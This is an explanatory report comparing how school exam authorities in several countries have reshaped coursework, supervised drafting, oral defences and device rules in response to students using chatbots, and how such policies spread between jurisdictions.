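Some respondents to the consultation argued against closing the exams completely. They thought a ban on digital resources would make the exam a worse test of extended writing, and that teachers would drop digital methods in class to prepare students for it. They also worried that the exam would differ too much from how students work during the year. Norway kept the source extracts and dropped the notes, and Mackinnon reports that teachers seem to have accepted the result so far.

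The change covers a small part of Norwegian assessment, since most grades come from teachers' continuous assessment during the year. For these grades, the government recommends that teachers set varied tasks and ask students to explain how they reached a claim.

From 2025, New Zealand students working towards level 1 of the NCEA, the country's school-leaving qualification, no longer write reports for external marking. The change affected English and social studies, where an exam or a portfolio replaced the report. The New Zealand Qualifications Authority did not expect it to alter the skills students have to show.

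That is plausible at level 1, the lowest of three levels, but less so for older students, who are supposed to learn to build a longer argument. Students at level 2 can still earn English credits with a portfolio of at least two pieces that they develop over time. Teachers have to supervise the writing closely, and the guidance suggests that they meet students at set points and look at any prompts given to a chatbot. Replacing a report with a portfolio is therefore safer only if teachers do this checking. New Zealand's school authorities may not learn much from the change anyway, because level 1 will disappear from 2028 as part of a wider reform.

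### Wales and Ireland keep more coursework

Wales has gone in the opposite direction from England. Schools there began teaching a new GCSE in English Language and Literature in 2025, and 40% of the marks come from internal assessment. As of June 2026, no student had completed the course, so it is too early to say how well the controls work.

The exam board WJEC, which runs the course, keeps some oversight of the 40%. It provides the stimulus material and changes it regularly, and most tasks have limits on time and length. Schools record discussions and upload evidence to a central system for moderators. Some tasks are linked. For example, a group discussion leads into a piece of creative writing, or an oral presentation builds on a written task, so a student who had a chatbot do one part may struggle with the next.

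Ireland is also expanding project work. In the revised Leaving Certificate subjects that schools began teaching in September 2025, at least 40% of the marks come from components outside the final written exam. In biology, chemistry and physics, students carry out an investigation and write a report on it, which the state's exam body marks. Irish teachers' unions have objected that schools can't reliably authenticate such work now that chatbots can write it. A science report is somewhat easier to authenticate than a history essay because students do the experiment at school, where the teacher can see whether they did it, but a chatbot could still write the analysis.

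Supporters of this approach think that good task design can partly replace supervision. Mackinnon argues that AI gives students no advantage on personalised tasks that focus on process and critical analysis, and that AI tools are often worse at reflection than at finished products. That may have been a reasonable view of early chatbots, but it is a risky basis for a qualification now, because a current model can compare any two novels a student names and write a convincing commentary on drafts that never existed. Personal tasks may still reduce misuse by making students more interested in doing the work themselves.

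The coursework in Wales and Ireland comes from reforms that both governments began for reasons that had little to do with AI. Wales has a new curriculum that gives teachers more say over what they teach, and Ireland wanted students to depend less on a few weeks of exams. Both governments would have to give up something they value to reverse these reforms.

### Devices in the exam room

Supervision works only if supervisors can see what students are using. On 24 November 2026 South Korea's acting education minister, Choi Eun-ok, announced tougher rules for tests in middle and high schools, after the top scorer in a national exam for tax accountants admitted cheating with a miniature camera, a smartphone and AI. The ministry had also filed criminal complaints over five students it found with smart glasses, a miniature camera, wireless earphones or smartphones in that month's university entrance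 exam, according to AsiaOne's *South Korea toughens school exam rules after smart-device cheating scandal* (2026). The previous minister had resigned two days before the announcement, after confusion over last-minute anti-cheating rules for the entrance exam.

A hidden camera can photograph the question paper, a phone can pass the picture to a chatbot, and an earpiece can read out the answer. An invigilator looking for a phone under the desk may see nothing wrong.

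Under the new South Korean rules, merely having a smart device in a school test counts as cheating. A student who is caught gets zero in every exam taken that day and could face expulsion. Previously, only the one exam was void. Schools will collect phones, store bags away from the exam room, turn off their Wi-Fi and monitor wireless signals. Students may also have to pass through a metal detector on the way in and again after going to the toilet.

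These measures apply to ordinary school tests because the marks count towards university admission. They show how the work of security grows when coursework moves into school. An exam board can insist on strict security for a few exams each summer, but a school that has students write every important essay under supervision needs some version of it all year. A teacher with 25 students is unlikely to search them all for earphones before an ordinary lesson.

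Metal detectors can also miss devices or cause trouble for students with braces or hearing aids. Smart glasses are especially awkward because many students need glasses to read the paper. Turning off the school's wireless internet doesn't stop a phone from using mobile data, which is presumably why the ministry also wants schools to monitor signals.

England is at an earlier stage. In his November letter, Bauckham gave the exam boards until 30 November to explain how they were dealing with wearable technology. He expects them to have trained invigilators to recognise it by the summer 2027 exams. He also wrote that the boards "cannot rely on invigilators alone" and should consider what else they can do. Having a phone is already a common offence in English exams, but phones are much easier to spot than smart glasses.

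Mackinnon correctly concludes that even exams can no longer guarantee that students don't use AI, but supervision still makes misuse much rarer, at least until smart glasses become as common as phones. South Korea found five cases among the hundreds of thousands of students who take its entrance exam, though there were surely others that nobody found. Cheating with a hidden camera takes money, preparation and nerve, and a student who is caught may be expelled, whereas a student cheating on a take-home essay only has to open a browser tab.

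### What students lose

JCQ writes that its members value coursework because it tests skills that exams can't. Mackinnon cites the OECD's view that assessed extended writing is a good test of creativity and of analytical and critical thinking.

If the history student wrote about the First World War in an exam instead of a 1,500-word essay, she would have perhaps 45 minutes and a question she had not seen. She would have to recall and organise evidence quickly, which is a useful skill. But the exam would not show whether she can find a book that contradicts her textbook, notice that her second and fourth paragraphs are inconsistent, or throw away a weak draft and start again. Historians spend most of their time on this kind of work, and so do many people who write reports for a living.

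Schools also tend to teach what counts toward grades. If Ofqual drops the A-level history essay, some teachers will still assign long research projects, but they will have less reason to spend several weeks of the year on them. England offers the Extended Project Qualification, worth about half an A-level, in which students choose a topic, keep a log of their work and present the results. It has no exam, and universities seem to value it, but it is optional. Singapore, which assesses languages entirely by exam, makes a group project a compulsory part of its pre-university course. The project keeps research in the curriculum without adding it to every subject.

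Supervised writing after research, as in Northern Ireland, keeps more of the benefits of coursework than an exam does. Students can still choose sources and develop an argument. Their main loss is the chance to redraft at length, and the school loses lesson time. If students write 500 words an hour, a 3,500-word A-level essay takes seven hours, which is more than a week of history lessons. Ofqual could reduce the word limit, but the essay would then be closer to an exam answer.

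Some students do badly in timed exams for reasons that have little to do with what they know, such as slow writing, panic, illness or still learning the language. Coursework gives them another chance. Suppose a student earns 80% on coursework and 60% in the exams. If coursework counts for 20% of the total, she gets 64%. Without it she gets 60%, which could lower her grade. A student who would have earned 60% on both, but uses a chatbot to get 80% on the coursework, gains the same four points. Removing coursework takes those points away from both students, and an examiner who sees only the marks can't tell the two apart.

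Exam arrangements such as extra time protect some of these students. NESA now lets students with permanent needs apply for HSC exam provisions from Year 10, about two years before the exams. This helps a student with a diagnosed condition more than one who needs longer to think. Supervised coursework could help both if schools let students work over several sessions instead of under a strict time limit.

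School authorities in New South Wales and England do not appear to have published any estimate of which students would lose marks if take-home work counted for less. Exam boards in England could make one fairly easily, because they have separate coursework and exam marks for everyone who took A-level history in 2019, before the pandemic and ChatGPT. They could remove the coursework, recalculate the grades and see whether the students who dropped a grade were more likely to be disabled, poor or learning English as a second language.

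## Checking authorship through drafts and spoken questions

Writing under supervision takes up lesson time, and students lose the chance to redraft at length. An authority can instead let them keep writing at home and require other evidence that they have the skills and knowledge the essay shows. A teacher might watch a student write the first draft, look at a record of how the essay developed, or question her about it afterwards. If our history student argues in her essay that Germany was mainly to blame for the First World War, she should be able to explain why she doesn't blame Russia for mobilising before Germany did.

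Schools can check drafts and ask students spoken questions without having to prove that a chatbot wrote anything. But each check happens at a particular moment, and a student can use a chatbot before or after it.

### Logs and version history

Regular meetings with students are an old way to check authorship. *Higher English portfolio* (2015), a guide for Scottish teachers, suggested progress meetings and short spot-check interviews to confirm that students had done their own writing.

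In England's Extended Project Qualification, a record of how students did the work is part of the assessment. The course takes 120 guided learning hours, according to Mackinnon, and in AQA's version the school must formally approve each student's title and aims. Students note their plans and changes of direction in a production log, which they hand in with the finished project.

The log helps catch a student who turns up in the last week with a complete project and no account of how she got there. It does little against one who plans ahead, because a chatbot can write the log too, including plausible dead ends. A log is therefore only about as useful as the supervisor's conversations with the student. A supervisor who discussed her sources with her every few weeks can compare the entries with what she said at the time. Some exam bodies also give marks for how a piece developed, an approach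 that Mackinnon calls "process over product". This encourages students to draft properly, but also to invent drafts.

Google Docs automatically saves earlier versions of a document with the time of each change, and Microsoft Word does the same for files stored online. A teacher with access to this revision history can see whether a student wrote an essay sentence by sentence or pasted it in all at once. In the Hingham case in Massachusetts, the revision history was probably better evidence than the Turnitin flag.

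A student who expects the teacher to check the document's version history can open the chatbot on her phone and type its essay in herself. At 30 words a minute, 1,500 words take 50 minutes, and she can spread the typing over a week and change a few phrases. Browser extensions can also do the typing, with pauses and corrections. Honest students can look guilty too, for example if they write by hand or in a notes app and then copy the finished text into the document.

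Version history is more useful for clearing a student of suspicion than for proving misconduct. A record of her moving, cutting and rewording paragraphs over two weeks is decent evidence that she wrote the essay, since it takes effort to fake. A short history may only mean that she works offline. In New South Wales, where a suspected student has to show that the work is hers, it makes sense for students to write each assignment in a single online document from the start.

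### Scotland's supervised first draft

In Scotland, students taking English at National 5, Higher or Advanced Higher, usually aged 15 to 18, submit a piece of creative or discursive writing worth 30% of the grade. *English* (2024), a notice from the Scottish Qualifications Authority (since replaced by Qualifications Scotland), announced that from 2024–25 students must write their first draft in class under the teacher's supervision. At National 5 and Higher, this applies to the whole draft. Students can do research beforehand, and afterwards they revise the piece independently and finish it under looser supervision, as before.

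The teacher then has a sample of what the student can write without help from a tutor, a parent or a chatbot. SQA expected this to help teachers notice unusual changes in quality or content between the draft and the final piece.

Qualifications Scotland evaluated the rule in autumn 2025. *Evaluation of the changes to English writing assessment* (Hill, 2026) reports surveys of 425 teachers and lecturers and 1,176 students, ten interviews with teachers, and a student focus group. The teachers surveyed were about 16% of Scotland's English teachers, but the students were 1% to 2% of those taking the courses. Both groups chose to take part, so people with strong views are probably over-represented.

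| Statement | Agreed | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Teachers: the change made me more confident in authenticating work | 43% | 36% |
| Teachers: it made the assessment more reliable | 46% | 35% |
| Teachers: it made practice more consistent between schools | 24% | 47% |
| Teachers: it caused significant logistical challenges | 75% | 12% |
| Students: it lets teachers ensure that work is our own | 73% | 12% |
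| Students: it is fair to everyone | 52% | 27% |
| Students: drafting in class felt stressful | 49% | 23% |
| Students: it made it hard to do my best work | 44% | 26% |

Hill's summary is more positive about authentication, saying that a majority of teachers suggested it had become easier. That majority comes from the comments teachers wrote when Hill asked about the benefits of the change. The 43% is a better guide because it comes from a direct question to everyone. Even the 43% may understate the draft's usefulness, since some teachers said they could already tell whether work was authentic, and a few schools had supervised drafts before the rule existed.

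The weak point is the redraft, because students take home a draft in their own words and can ask a chatbot to improve it. The final piece should be better than the first draft, so a teacher can't treat improvement as evidence of cheating. Some teachers thought the unsupervised second draft defeated the purpose of supervising the first.

Students can also use AI before they write the draft. Some comments in Hill's survey suggested that students had prepared a piece with AI and tried to remember it in class. Others pointed out that a teacher can't see every iPad in the room, and teachers agreed. A few schools had software that let teachers follow students' screens, but most did not.

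The rule makes the laziest kind of cheating much harder. A student can no longer hand in a chatbot's essay without having written one herself, and if the final essay bears no relation to her draft, the teacher can show her the mismatch. Several students also thought the rule would make teachers less likely to accuse them unjustly.

Schools have applied the rule very differently, and only 24% of teachers thought practice had become more consistent. Some schools ran the draft like an exam, while others let students use the internet. In some, students wrote only a 500-word sample, although the course specification requires the full draft. In one area each student had an iPad, but elsewhere students typed on their own phones or wrote by hand and copied the piece out again at home. These differences affect how well the draft works as a check and how hard it is to write.

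The main drawback is lost teaching time. One teacher estimated that each class lost at least a week, and another, whose students wrote two pieces, had lost three weeks. Absent students had to catch up under supervision, which teachers found very hard to arrange. Some schools responded by teaching only one type of writing, so students may now get less writing practice. However, some teachers said that more students handed in their work on time, and several said that students took the writing more seriously.

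Teachers who still suspect a student don't always know what to do. The course specification tells them not to submit work if they doubt it is the student's own, but a few said their school's leaders would not back them if the student denied using AI.

SQA (2025) reported that the change "did not affect performance" at Higher and reached the same conclusion for National 5. If many students had previously handed in chatbot essays that were better than their own work, marks should have fallen. Perhaps few had, or perhaps those students now recover the lost marks when they redraft, but the results can't show which explanation is right.

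Qualifications Scotland believes its approach is "working well at present". This is a generous reading of the evaluation, which measured opinions rather than misuse and found opinions divided. The exam body could learn more by collecting a sample of first drafts with the final pieces and checking how much changed and whether the changes look like a teenager's revisions.

Many teachers would rather reform the portfolio by moving it into the exam or marking the supervised draft itself. One argument for keeping it is fairness. The EIS, Scotland's largest teaching union, argues in its *Advice on N5 and Higher English Folio* that assessment by exam alone disadvantages poorer students, and that a portfolio is closer to how people really write. All the students in Hill's focus group preferred coursework to an exam. Supervised drafting also helps some poorer students by giving them a place to write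 and limiting the help their classmates can get from private tutors.

### Linking written and spoken work

An exam board can also set a second task that depends on the first, to make things harder for students who didn't write the first one themselves. WJEC does this in Wales. Another board, Cambridge OCR, asks A-level students for an academic poster that draws on their written assignment, according to Mackinnon.

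A poster made at home adds little security, because the chatbot that wrote the essay can also design the poster. A talk is harder to fake, although a student can learn a script. The questions at the end are usually the most useful part, because the student can't know them in advance.

The weight of the spoken part also matters. In Singapore's compulsory group project it carries 50% of the mark, so a student who understands little of her group's report loses a lot even if nobody accuses her of anything. Three students in a group may have written their parts honestly and the fourth may not have, so the examiners have to question each student about the whole report, not just the part they presented.

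Denmark's marketing trial similarly combines a project, for which students could use AI, with an oral exam on it. STUK (2026) has extended the trial to summer 2027, still with AI allowed, and wants to find out whether a revised format gives students at different schools more equal conditions for assessment.

### What an oral defence can show

In an oral defence, a student answers questions about written work she has submitted. The examiners can ask our history student why she trusted one historian over another, what she cut from an earlier version, or what evidence would change her mind. They can also ask her to explain a phrase from page three, such as "structural determinism". If she can't, the examiners learn something about her grasp of the subject, but not necessarily whether she wrote the page, since she may have borrowed the phrase from a book without understanding it.

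A student who lets a chatbot write her essay and then studies it carefully could do well when questioned about it. A history examiner may not mind too much, since the student has learned a good deal about, for example, the causes of a war, though she hasn't practised finding the sources or building the argument. An English examiner should mind a lot more, because the Scottish portfolio assesses writing, and a student can talk fluently about a short story she could never have written. A supervised draft is the better check for that kind of work.

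How much a student can gain from using a chatbot also depends on whether the examiners mark the essay or only the conversation. The Danish exam order, published by Retsinformation, the state's legal database, allows examiners to use a written product only as the basis for their questions or to grade it as well. If they grade only the conversation, polished chatbot prose earns the student no marks directly. If they grade the essay too, a student who defends it poorly can still keep some of the marks gained by using the chatbot.

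In *Vedr. snyd med digitale hjælpemidler*, the Danish agency STUK tells examiners not to lower a student's mark because they are convinced she cheated. They must let her finish, mark her answers as if she had not cheated, and then report their suspicion to the head of her school, who investigates and decides. A poor answer therefore affects her mark only through its quality, and an accusation of cheating needs its own evidence. In the same letter, the agency tells teachers that it knows of no reliable AI-text detector, so Danish schools have more reason than most to rely on conversation with students.

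### Denmark's emergency measures

Denmark's education minister, Magnus Heunicke, announced in June 2026 that an emergency package would come after the summer. He said students were quite obviously using AI in very inappropriate ways in some types of exam, according to B.T.'s *Regeringen vil bremse AI-brug i gymnasiet med strakspakke* (2026).

The package came in August with three measures:

- Students must orally defend the *større skriftlige opgave* (SSO), the major written assignment in the higher preparatory programme, known as hf.
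- Schools should use software that monitors students' screens during exams, and a firewall that filters what they can reach in exams and in class.
- Schools should have students do more of their written assignments on site under controlled conditions.

Only the defence is a requirement. The ministry called on schools to adopt the other two.

English-language reports made the oral defence sound broader than it is. Orie's *Danish high schoolers will have to verbally defend written assignments* describes a rule for all exams written at home. B.T., relaying the ministry's press release, mentions only the SSO, which covers about 9,000 students a year, a figure that TechRepublic's *Denmark Adds Oral Defenses to Curb AI Cheating in High Schools* (2026) also gives. The two descriptions may differ little in practice, because students at the general upper secondary schools have for years taken an oral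 exam on their own final project, the SRP. The new rule mostly extends this kind of check to hf students.

Some Danish educators would go further and use the SRP's oral exam as a reason to relax the rules on writing. Danske Gymnasier wants a trial in which students may use AI while they plan and write the project, then reflect on how they used it in the oral exam. *Lad os tillade AI i SRP'en*, an opinion piece in Gymnasieskolen, argues that allowing AI in the SRP would make it more credible to forbid it elsewhere. It assumes that schools will get no extra money to deal with AI, and the SRP already has an oral exam.

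Organisations of school leaders, teachers and students welcomed the August package but also wanted longer-term solutions. Anders Frikke, who chairs the upper secondary teachers' union, told the minister that students should declare their use of AI in major assignments. He also wanted them to prepare for oral exams without AI, which would rule out the format that Denmark had just tried in English. His concern is serious for any exam that lets students prepare after seeing the question. It matters less for an SSO defence if the examiners ask about details the student could not have anticipated.

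Oscar Tønsberg Hoffmann, who chairs one of the students' associations, warned against moving written work from home to school without improving what students learn from it. In November, Westmark (2026) reported in *Danish teachers and students want clearer AI rules* that teachers and students were still asking for clarity after marks in written Danish had fallen.

In Denmark, the government's expert group on ChatGPT considered it impossible to supervise the AI ban in exams effectively, according to *Generativ kunstig intelligens i skolen* (Vedersø, 2024). Software can record what happens on a student's laptop, and a firewall can block a chatbot on the school's network, but neither can detect a phone in the student's pocket. Together they should stop casual use, which helps in an exam hall full of laptops.

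Monitoring also collects a lot of personal data. In 2019 the Danish data protection agency criticised a school in Fredericia for how it handled students' data when using the monitoring program ExamCookie. According to a written answer to Folketinget, the Danish parliament, schools must weigh the data they collect against their purpose for collecting it, and may give the supplier only the data it needs. Encouragement from the minister doesn't remove that duty, so each school still has to justify the software it chooses.

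Most of the first round of defences has yet to take place. STUK's calendar for exam planners, *Oversigt over vigtige datoer i eksamensplanlægningen 2026/2027* (2026), puts the main writing periods for the SSO between January and early May 2027. Students who take hf one subject at a time could start earlier, with examiners assigned from October 2026. The August version of the calendar gives no dates for the defences. The ministry had said it would work out the format with schools. As of early December nobody appears to have published results.

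### What 9,000 defences cost

If each defence lasts 20 minutes, 9,000 defences take 3,000 hours. With both the student's teacher and an external examiner present, they take 6,000 hours of examiners' time. Ten more minutes per student for agreeing on a mark and bringing in the next student would raise the total to 9,000 hours.

For a whole country, 3,000 hours is not a huge amount, since two full-time teachers work roughly that much in a year. But the hours would not be spread evenly. A teacher who supervised 25 students would spend more than eight hours on the defences alone, probably within a week or two and on top of normal lessons, and would also have to reread each essay to ask decent questions about it.

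By the estimate in the last section, a class needs about seven hours to write a 3,500-word essay under supervision in school. One teacher can supervise the whole class at once, so 20-minute individual defences take more of the teacher's time when there are more than 21 students. With defences, though, each student gives up 20 minutes instead of seven hours of lessons. A school's choice between the two will depend on whether it is shorter of teachers or lesson time.

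If a school spot-checked one student in five, picked at random, it would hold 1,800 defences instead of 9,000, and the time would fall to 600 hours per examiner. This works for checking authorship, since every student would have to prepare as if she might be chosen, but not when the conversation counts towards the mark, because then every student has to have one.

### Whether spoken exams are fair

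Two examiners can judge the same spoken answer differently. Davidsen and Paulsen (2026), in *Fair og synlig bedømmelse*, a presentation from Aalborg University, say that students experience oral exams as subjective and opaque, and rarely know what the examiners gave weight to or why they got their mark. Davidsen and Paulsen are exploring whether AI could make the assessment more transparent without replacing the examiner's judgement.

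Written exams have safeguards that are hard to reproduce in a spoken defence. An external marker can read a script without knowing whose it is, and a second marker can read the same script a month later. In a defence the examiners see and hear the student, so her confidence, accent or reputation at the school may influence them. They also ask each student different questions, some harder than others. An external examiner, a shared marking scheme and a few common questions all help. A recording would let someone else review a disputed mark, although it might make nervous students more nervous.

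An anxious student may go blank when questioned about an essay she wrote entirely herself. Nearly half of the Scottish students found writing a draft in class stressful, and a few specifically mentioned the teacher watching them. Answering questions alone in front of two adults is likely to be more stressful for many of them.

A student who is still learning the language may spend two weeks finding the right words for her essay, but she has only a few seconds to find them in a spoken defence. She may therefore write better than she speaks without having cheated. Examiners who treat this difference as a warning sign will suspect second-language writers more often than others. Critics made the same complaint about early AI detectors.

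The risk is greatest when examiners use a defence to decide whether the student wrote the work. Suppose, with invented figures, that 900 of the 9,000 Danish students had a chatbot write most of their SSO, and that examiners correctly identify 630 of them. If examiners also wrongly accuse 2% of the 8,100 honest students, because those students are nervous or speak Danish poorly, that makes 162 false accusations, about one in five of the total. Unlike students flagged by a detector, these 162 would have had a chance to explain themselves, but nerves or weak Danish would have made their explanations unconvincing.

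Examiners can lower that risk by asking how the student produced the work, which the university examiners in the OIA case failed to do. Someone who wrote an essay can usually remember where she got stuck, even if she can't summarise a theory under pressure. She can also bring her notes.

Schools can make a spoken defence easier without making it less informative. They can let the student keep the essay in front of her, start with a simple question about why she chose the topic, and give her time to think. In history, examiners can accept a correct answer in clumsy sentences, because they aren't testing her language. If a defence goes badly and the examiners are unsure why, they can have her write a page on the same question under supervision. This gives a second chance to a student who writes better than she speaks.

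## Whether authorities learned from one another

By the end of 2026, authorities had tried blocks, rules, detectors, penalties, supervision and spoken checks, often in neighbouring places at the same time. Each could have avoided some trouble by finding out how a measure had worked elsewhere. Scotland, for example, began supervising first drafts two years before Ofqual told England's exam boards that it would propose changes to A-level coursework.

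In 1932 the US Supreme Court justice Louis Brandeis wrote that a single state could serve as a laboratory, trying out a policy without risk to the rest of the country. Other states could then copy whatever worked. States and countries have tried different policies on AI, but learning from them also requires somebody to measure the results and other authorities to act on them.

### Four ways a policy can spread

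Political scientists call the spread of a policy from one jurisdiction to others policy diffusion. Learning from results is only one of its causes. Suppose that another Australian state decides to limit take-home tasks, as New South Wales did in September 2026. It could have any of these reasons:

| Cause | Why the state adopts the limit | What an observer would expect to see |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | The limit worked in New South Wales | The state waits for results, and states drop measures that failed |
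| Imitation | New South Wales is a large and respected authority | The state moves before any results exist, perhaps using the same wording |
| Competition | Universities might trust its certificate less than its neighbour's | States whose students compete for the same university places follow quickly |
| Pressure | A law, a funder or a national body requires it | The state moves just before a deadline, and its wording follows the law |

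The timing of decisions is the most useful clue to whether authorities learned from one another. The first students with capped Year 12 tasks take their exams in late 2027, so a state that copies the cap before then can't be learning from its effect on marks. It could still learn practical things, such as how schools coped with rewriting their assessment plans at short notice. Similarly, Chicago blocked AI tools about two months after New York and Los Angeles restricted them, when neither city had any results to learn from.

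### What American states took from one another

The fullest evidence is Memon and colleagues' analysis of AI guidance from 35 states and Puerto Rico (counted as a state from here on). The 36 documents total 1,539 pages, from two for Hawaii to 408 for Illinois. Two of the researchers separately answered 30 questions about each document, such as whether it addresses students directly, and their answers matched 86.3% of the time. After settling the differences, they had an AI model answer the same questions as a check. Its answers differed from theirs in 145 of 1,080 cases, and after a second look they changed 60 of their own.

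The documents discuss many of the same topics. All but one discuss academic integrity, and 27 discuss redesigning lessons or assessments in response to AI. Only eight address students directly.

The researchers tested whether a state's circumstances explained which topics it covered, comparing states by party control, spending per pupil, broadband access and student demographics. Only one of the 16 comparisons showed a clear link. States that discuss tribal communities have a much higher share of Native American students, with a median of 10.3% against 0.4% in the others. States that discuss rural or underserved schools tended to have more Democrats in the legislature, but that result fell just short of statistical significance.

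With only 36 documents, tests like these can detect only large differences, so they could have missed a smaller link. The study also can't show whether Republican and Democratic states differ over academic integrity, because nearly every state mentions it.

The researchers also traced the documents' sources. They found 328, with a median of 19 per state, and 219 of them appear in only one state's guidance. On average, two states share 13% of the sources that either of them cites, or about four sources if each cites 19. States in the same part of the country share no more sources than states far apart.

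The sources that states share are mostly federal laws and a few national organisations. FERPA, a student privacy law, appears in 29 documents. The U.S. Department of Education appears in 28, as does TeachAI, a nonprofit initiative that publishes a toolkit for writing school AI guidance. Code.org, which promotes computer science teaching, and the nonprofit Digital Promise appear in 16 each. Code.org helped launch TeachAI, and the three organisations wrote the toolkit together, so a state that cites all three may be relying on one group of people.

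Wyoming used TeachAI's template word for word, and West Virginia and Utah adapted it. A computer comparison of the documents, including TeachAI's, found 6,239 shared ten-word phrases. That figure overstates the copying because the phrases overlap, so a copied 30-word sentence counts as 21 phrases. The comparison also found 88 identical or nearly identical sentences.

States borrowed much less from one another. If each of the 36 had cited all the others, there would have been 1,260 citations. Memon and colleagues found 61, and 15 states cited no other state. Of the 61, 36 were footnotes or reference-list entries and 17 were in lists of resources. In only eight did a state acknowledge taking something specific, such as a text, a model or a template.

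Several states borrowed from Washington State's guidance. North Carolina and Ohio built on its scale of permitted AI use and its advice that a person should begin and end any task that involves AI. Wisconsin and Wyoming also borrowed from Washington, and North Dakota used North Carolina's plan for introducing AI in schools. A scale of permitted use affects how teachers set work, so borrowing one is a real transfer of policy. But no one appears to have tested whether Washington's scale reduces misuse, so North Carolina and Ohio apparently chose it without evidence that it does.

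Memon helped to write Washington's guidance, and discloses this in the paper. A single researcher judged whether each citation was an adoption, and reclassified two citations of Washington as adoptions on a second reading. This probably did not distort the count, since Wisconsin and Wyoming say in their own documents that they borrowed or adapted the material.

### What the citations leave out

Citation counts are an imperfect measure of learning because a state official can cite a document without having learned much from it, or learn a great deal from a phone call and cite nothing. Comparing wording detects uncredited copying, but not ideas that an official took from another state's guidance and put in different words.

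The researchers also recorded which topics each state covered, but not what it advised. In August 2025, when 27 states had issued guidance, Ballotpedia noted that Hawaii and Washington warned teachers against AI detectors, while Mississippi told them to use detectors cautiously. Most of the other states didn't mention detectors. The study counts all three states as covering academic integrity, although a student whose essay was flagged would be treated quite differently depending on which state's advice the school followed.

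Later states also had more time to cite the older documents. Oregon published the first guidance in August 2023, and North Carolina and Washington published theirs in January 2024. But California published in September 2023 and only four states cite it, so Washington's guidance may have been easier to reuse. The study covers only the latest version of each document, so it can't show whether a state once credited a neighbour and later cut the reference.

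Nearly all of what states cited from one another was guidance rather than results, which matters most for the idea of states as laboratories. Of the 61 citations, 49 were to another state's AI guidance and 12 were to other material, such as policy templates. States also cited universities and think tanks, but the study doesn't record whether any of that research had measured a policy's effect on cheating.

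Memon and colleagues leave the question of why states copied to later research. Imitation seems the best explanation, because states took ready-made text from a few early or prominent authors when there were no results to learn from. The researchers suggest that state departments lacked the time and expertise to do more, and note that many had also relied on outside organisations when schools closed in 2020.

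Borrowing of this kind is often sensible. A small department has no reason to write its own summary of federal privacy law when TeachAI has a good one. But a weakness in the original reaches every state that copies it, and when 28 states cite the same toolkit, it may look as if each had separately judged it to be right. Memon and colleagues mention the legal scholars Charles Tyler and Heather Gerken, who argue that the laboratory idea overlooks the nonprofits, campaigners and funders who carry policies between states.

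### Laws that make districts follow

Pressure has begun to matter more, mainly pressure from states on their own districts. Most state guidance is voluntary, but by 10 June 2026 legislators in 27 states had introduced 71 bills on AI in teaching and enacted 11, according to the *Legislative Tracker* (2026) of FutureEd, a think tank at Georgetown University. New laws in Idaho, Maryland and Virginia require districts to adopt policies that match the state's framework or guidance. Oklahoma requires every district to have a written AI policy before the 2027–28 school year. A bill in West Virginia would automatically apply the state's model policy to any district that had not adopted a suitable one by July 2027.

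Within a few years, many districts in these states will probably have similar policies because of the laws, so the similarity won't be evidence that the policies work. A researcher who counted matching policies without checking the dates of the laws could easily mistake the similarity for districts learning from one another.

Authorities also sometimes arrive at similar rules without copying one another. Under Oklahoma law, AI must not be the main basis for grading or disciplining a student. Read literally, this would stop a teacher from failing an essay mainly because of a detector score, since a detector is an AI program. Ofqual gives England's exam boards much the same advice. There is no sign that Oklahoma's legislators took the idea from England, and anyone who knows that detectors make mistakes could arrive at it independently.

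Competition between authorities is harder to find. The international PISA tests of 15-year-olds will cover AI literacy for the first time in 2029, and FutureEd expects the results to show how American students compare with those abroad. That gives states a reason to teach students about AI, but no reason to act on coursework.

### Agreeing on a common text

Australia, Germany and the United Kingdom each have a body through which separate authorities can agree on a shared position. This should make it easier for the authorities to learn from one another, because the people who run the different systems already meet.

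In Australia, a national taskforce began work on a framework for generative AI in February 2023, soon after most of the states had blocked ChatGPT. It consulted unions, teachers, students and industry, according to *Australian Framework for Generative AI in Schools* (Furze, 2023). The final version has six principles and 25 guiding statements, and all the education ministers agreed to it in October 2023. Its purpose, as quoted by ENETOSH, a European network for safety and health education, is to help states align their existing approaches. Its text describes it as "aspirational".

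Each state then applied the framework in its own schools from early 2024. The framework was broad enough for South Australia, which had never blocked ChatGPT, to sign alongside the five states that had, but for the same reason it committed nobody to a particular policy on take-home work. New South Wales acted alone when it capped such tasks in 2026, through its own assessment authority.

The ministers agreed to review the framework every year. The Australian Department of Education's *2024 Review of the Australian Framework for Generative Artificial Intelligence in Schools* concludes that the framework was an "evidence-informed, best practice framework" that had correctly predicted risks such as the spread of deepfakes. The taskforce that led work on the framework also carried out the review, with ministers and member organisations reflecting on current problems. The department's published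 summary gives no figures on learning, misuse or anything else the framework was meant to affect. Researchers were still deciding what to study about how generative AI affects learning.

Assessment was not one of the taskforce's six areas of national work, which were workload, data security and privacy, equity, market power, research and copyright. Ministers endorsed the review in June 2025, and in August 2026 the Australian Department of Education's web page for the framework, *Australian Framework for Generative AI in Schools*, still listed no later review.

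The cooperation did help in dealing with suppliers. Education ministers gave $1 million to Education Services Australia, a company they own, to set out what schools expect of AI products. Suppliers are more likely to meet one national standard than eight separate ones. The standard adds to the authorities' joint purchasing power, but Queensland can't learn from it whether South Australia's chatbot led students to write more of their own essays.

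Germany's 16 state ministers of education coordinate through a standing conference, the KMK. In October 2024 they adopted joint recommendations on AI in schools, including some on how examinations should change. Each state decides how to put them into practice, much as in Australia. The recommendations do not appear to set a common measure of misuse that the states could use to compare their results later.

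The UK exam boards went furthest, because their common text contains rules that schools must follow. JCQ's guidance applies the same definition of AI misuse and the same usual penalties in England, Wales and Northern Ireland. It also includes real cases that individual boards have decided, so a teacher in Cardiff can read how AQA treated two history students in England and warn her own class. The cases show how boards punish misuse but not which precautions prevent it.

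Shared guidance can also spread mistakes, because every school that relies on JCQ's gets the same outdated account of how detectors work. The nations shared rules but still disagreed about how much coursework to keep. Wales expanded it, while England considered cutting what it had left.

In all three systems, coordination mainly spread wording, definitions and, in Britain, penalties. This helps students who move between schools and teachers who want to know the rule. Coordination spread little evidence, largely because the members had collected very little.

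### Scotland looks abroad

Qualifications Scotland made a more deliberate attempt to learn from other systems. In June 2026 it published Mackinnon's review of how seven of them assess writing, along with a literature review and its own evaluation of supervised first drafts. Most authorities have published nothing similar.

England, Wales and Northern Ireland were on the list because people in Scotland compare themselves with their neighbours first. Mackinnon chose Norway, New Zealand, Singapore and British Columbia because each had a favourable policy on AI and some feature relevant to Scotland's present or planned qualifications. British Columbia, for instance, relies heavily on portfolios and teacher assessment, which interested Scotland as it reformed its own courses.

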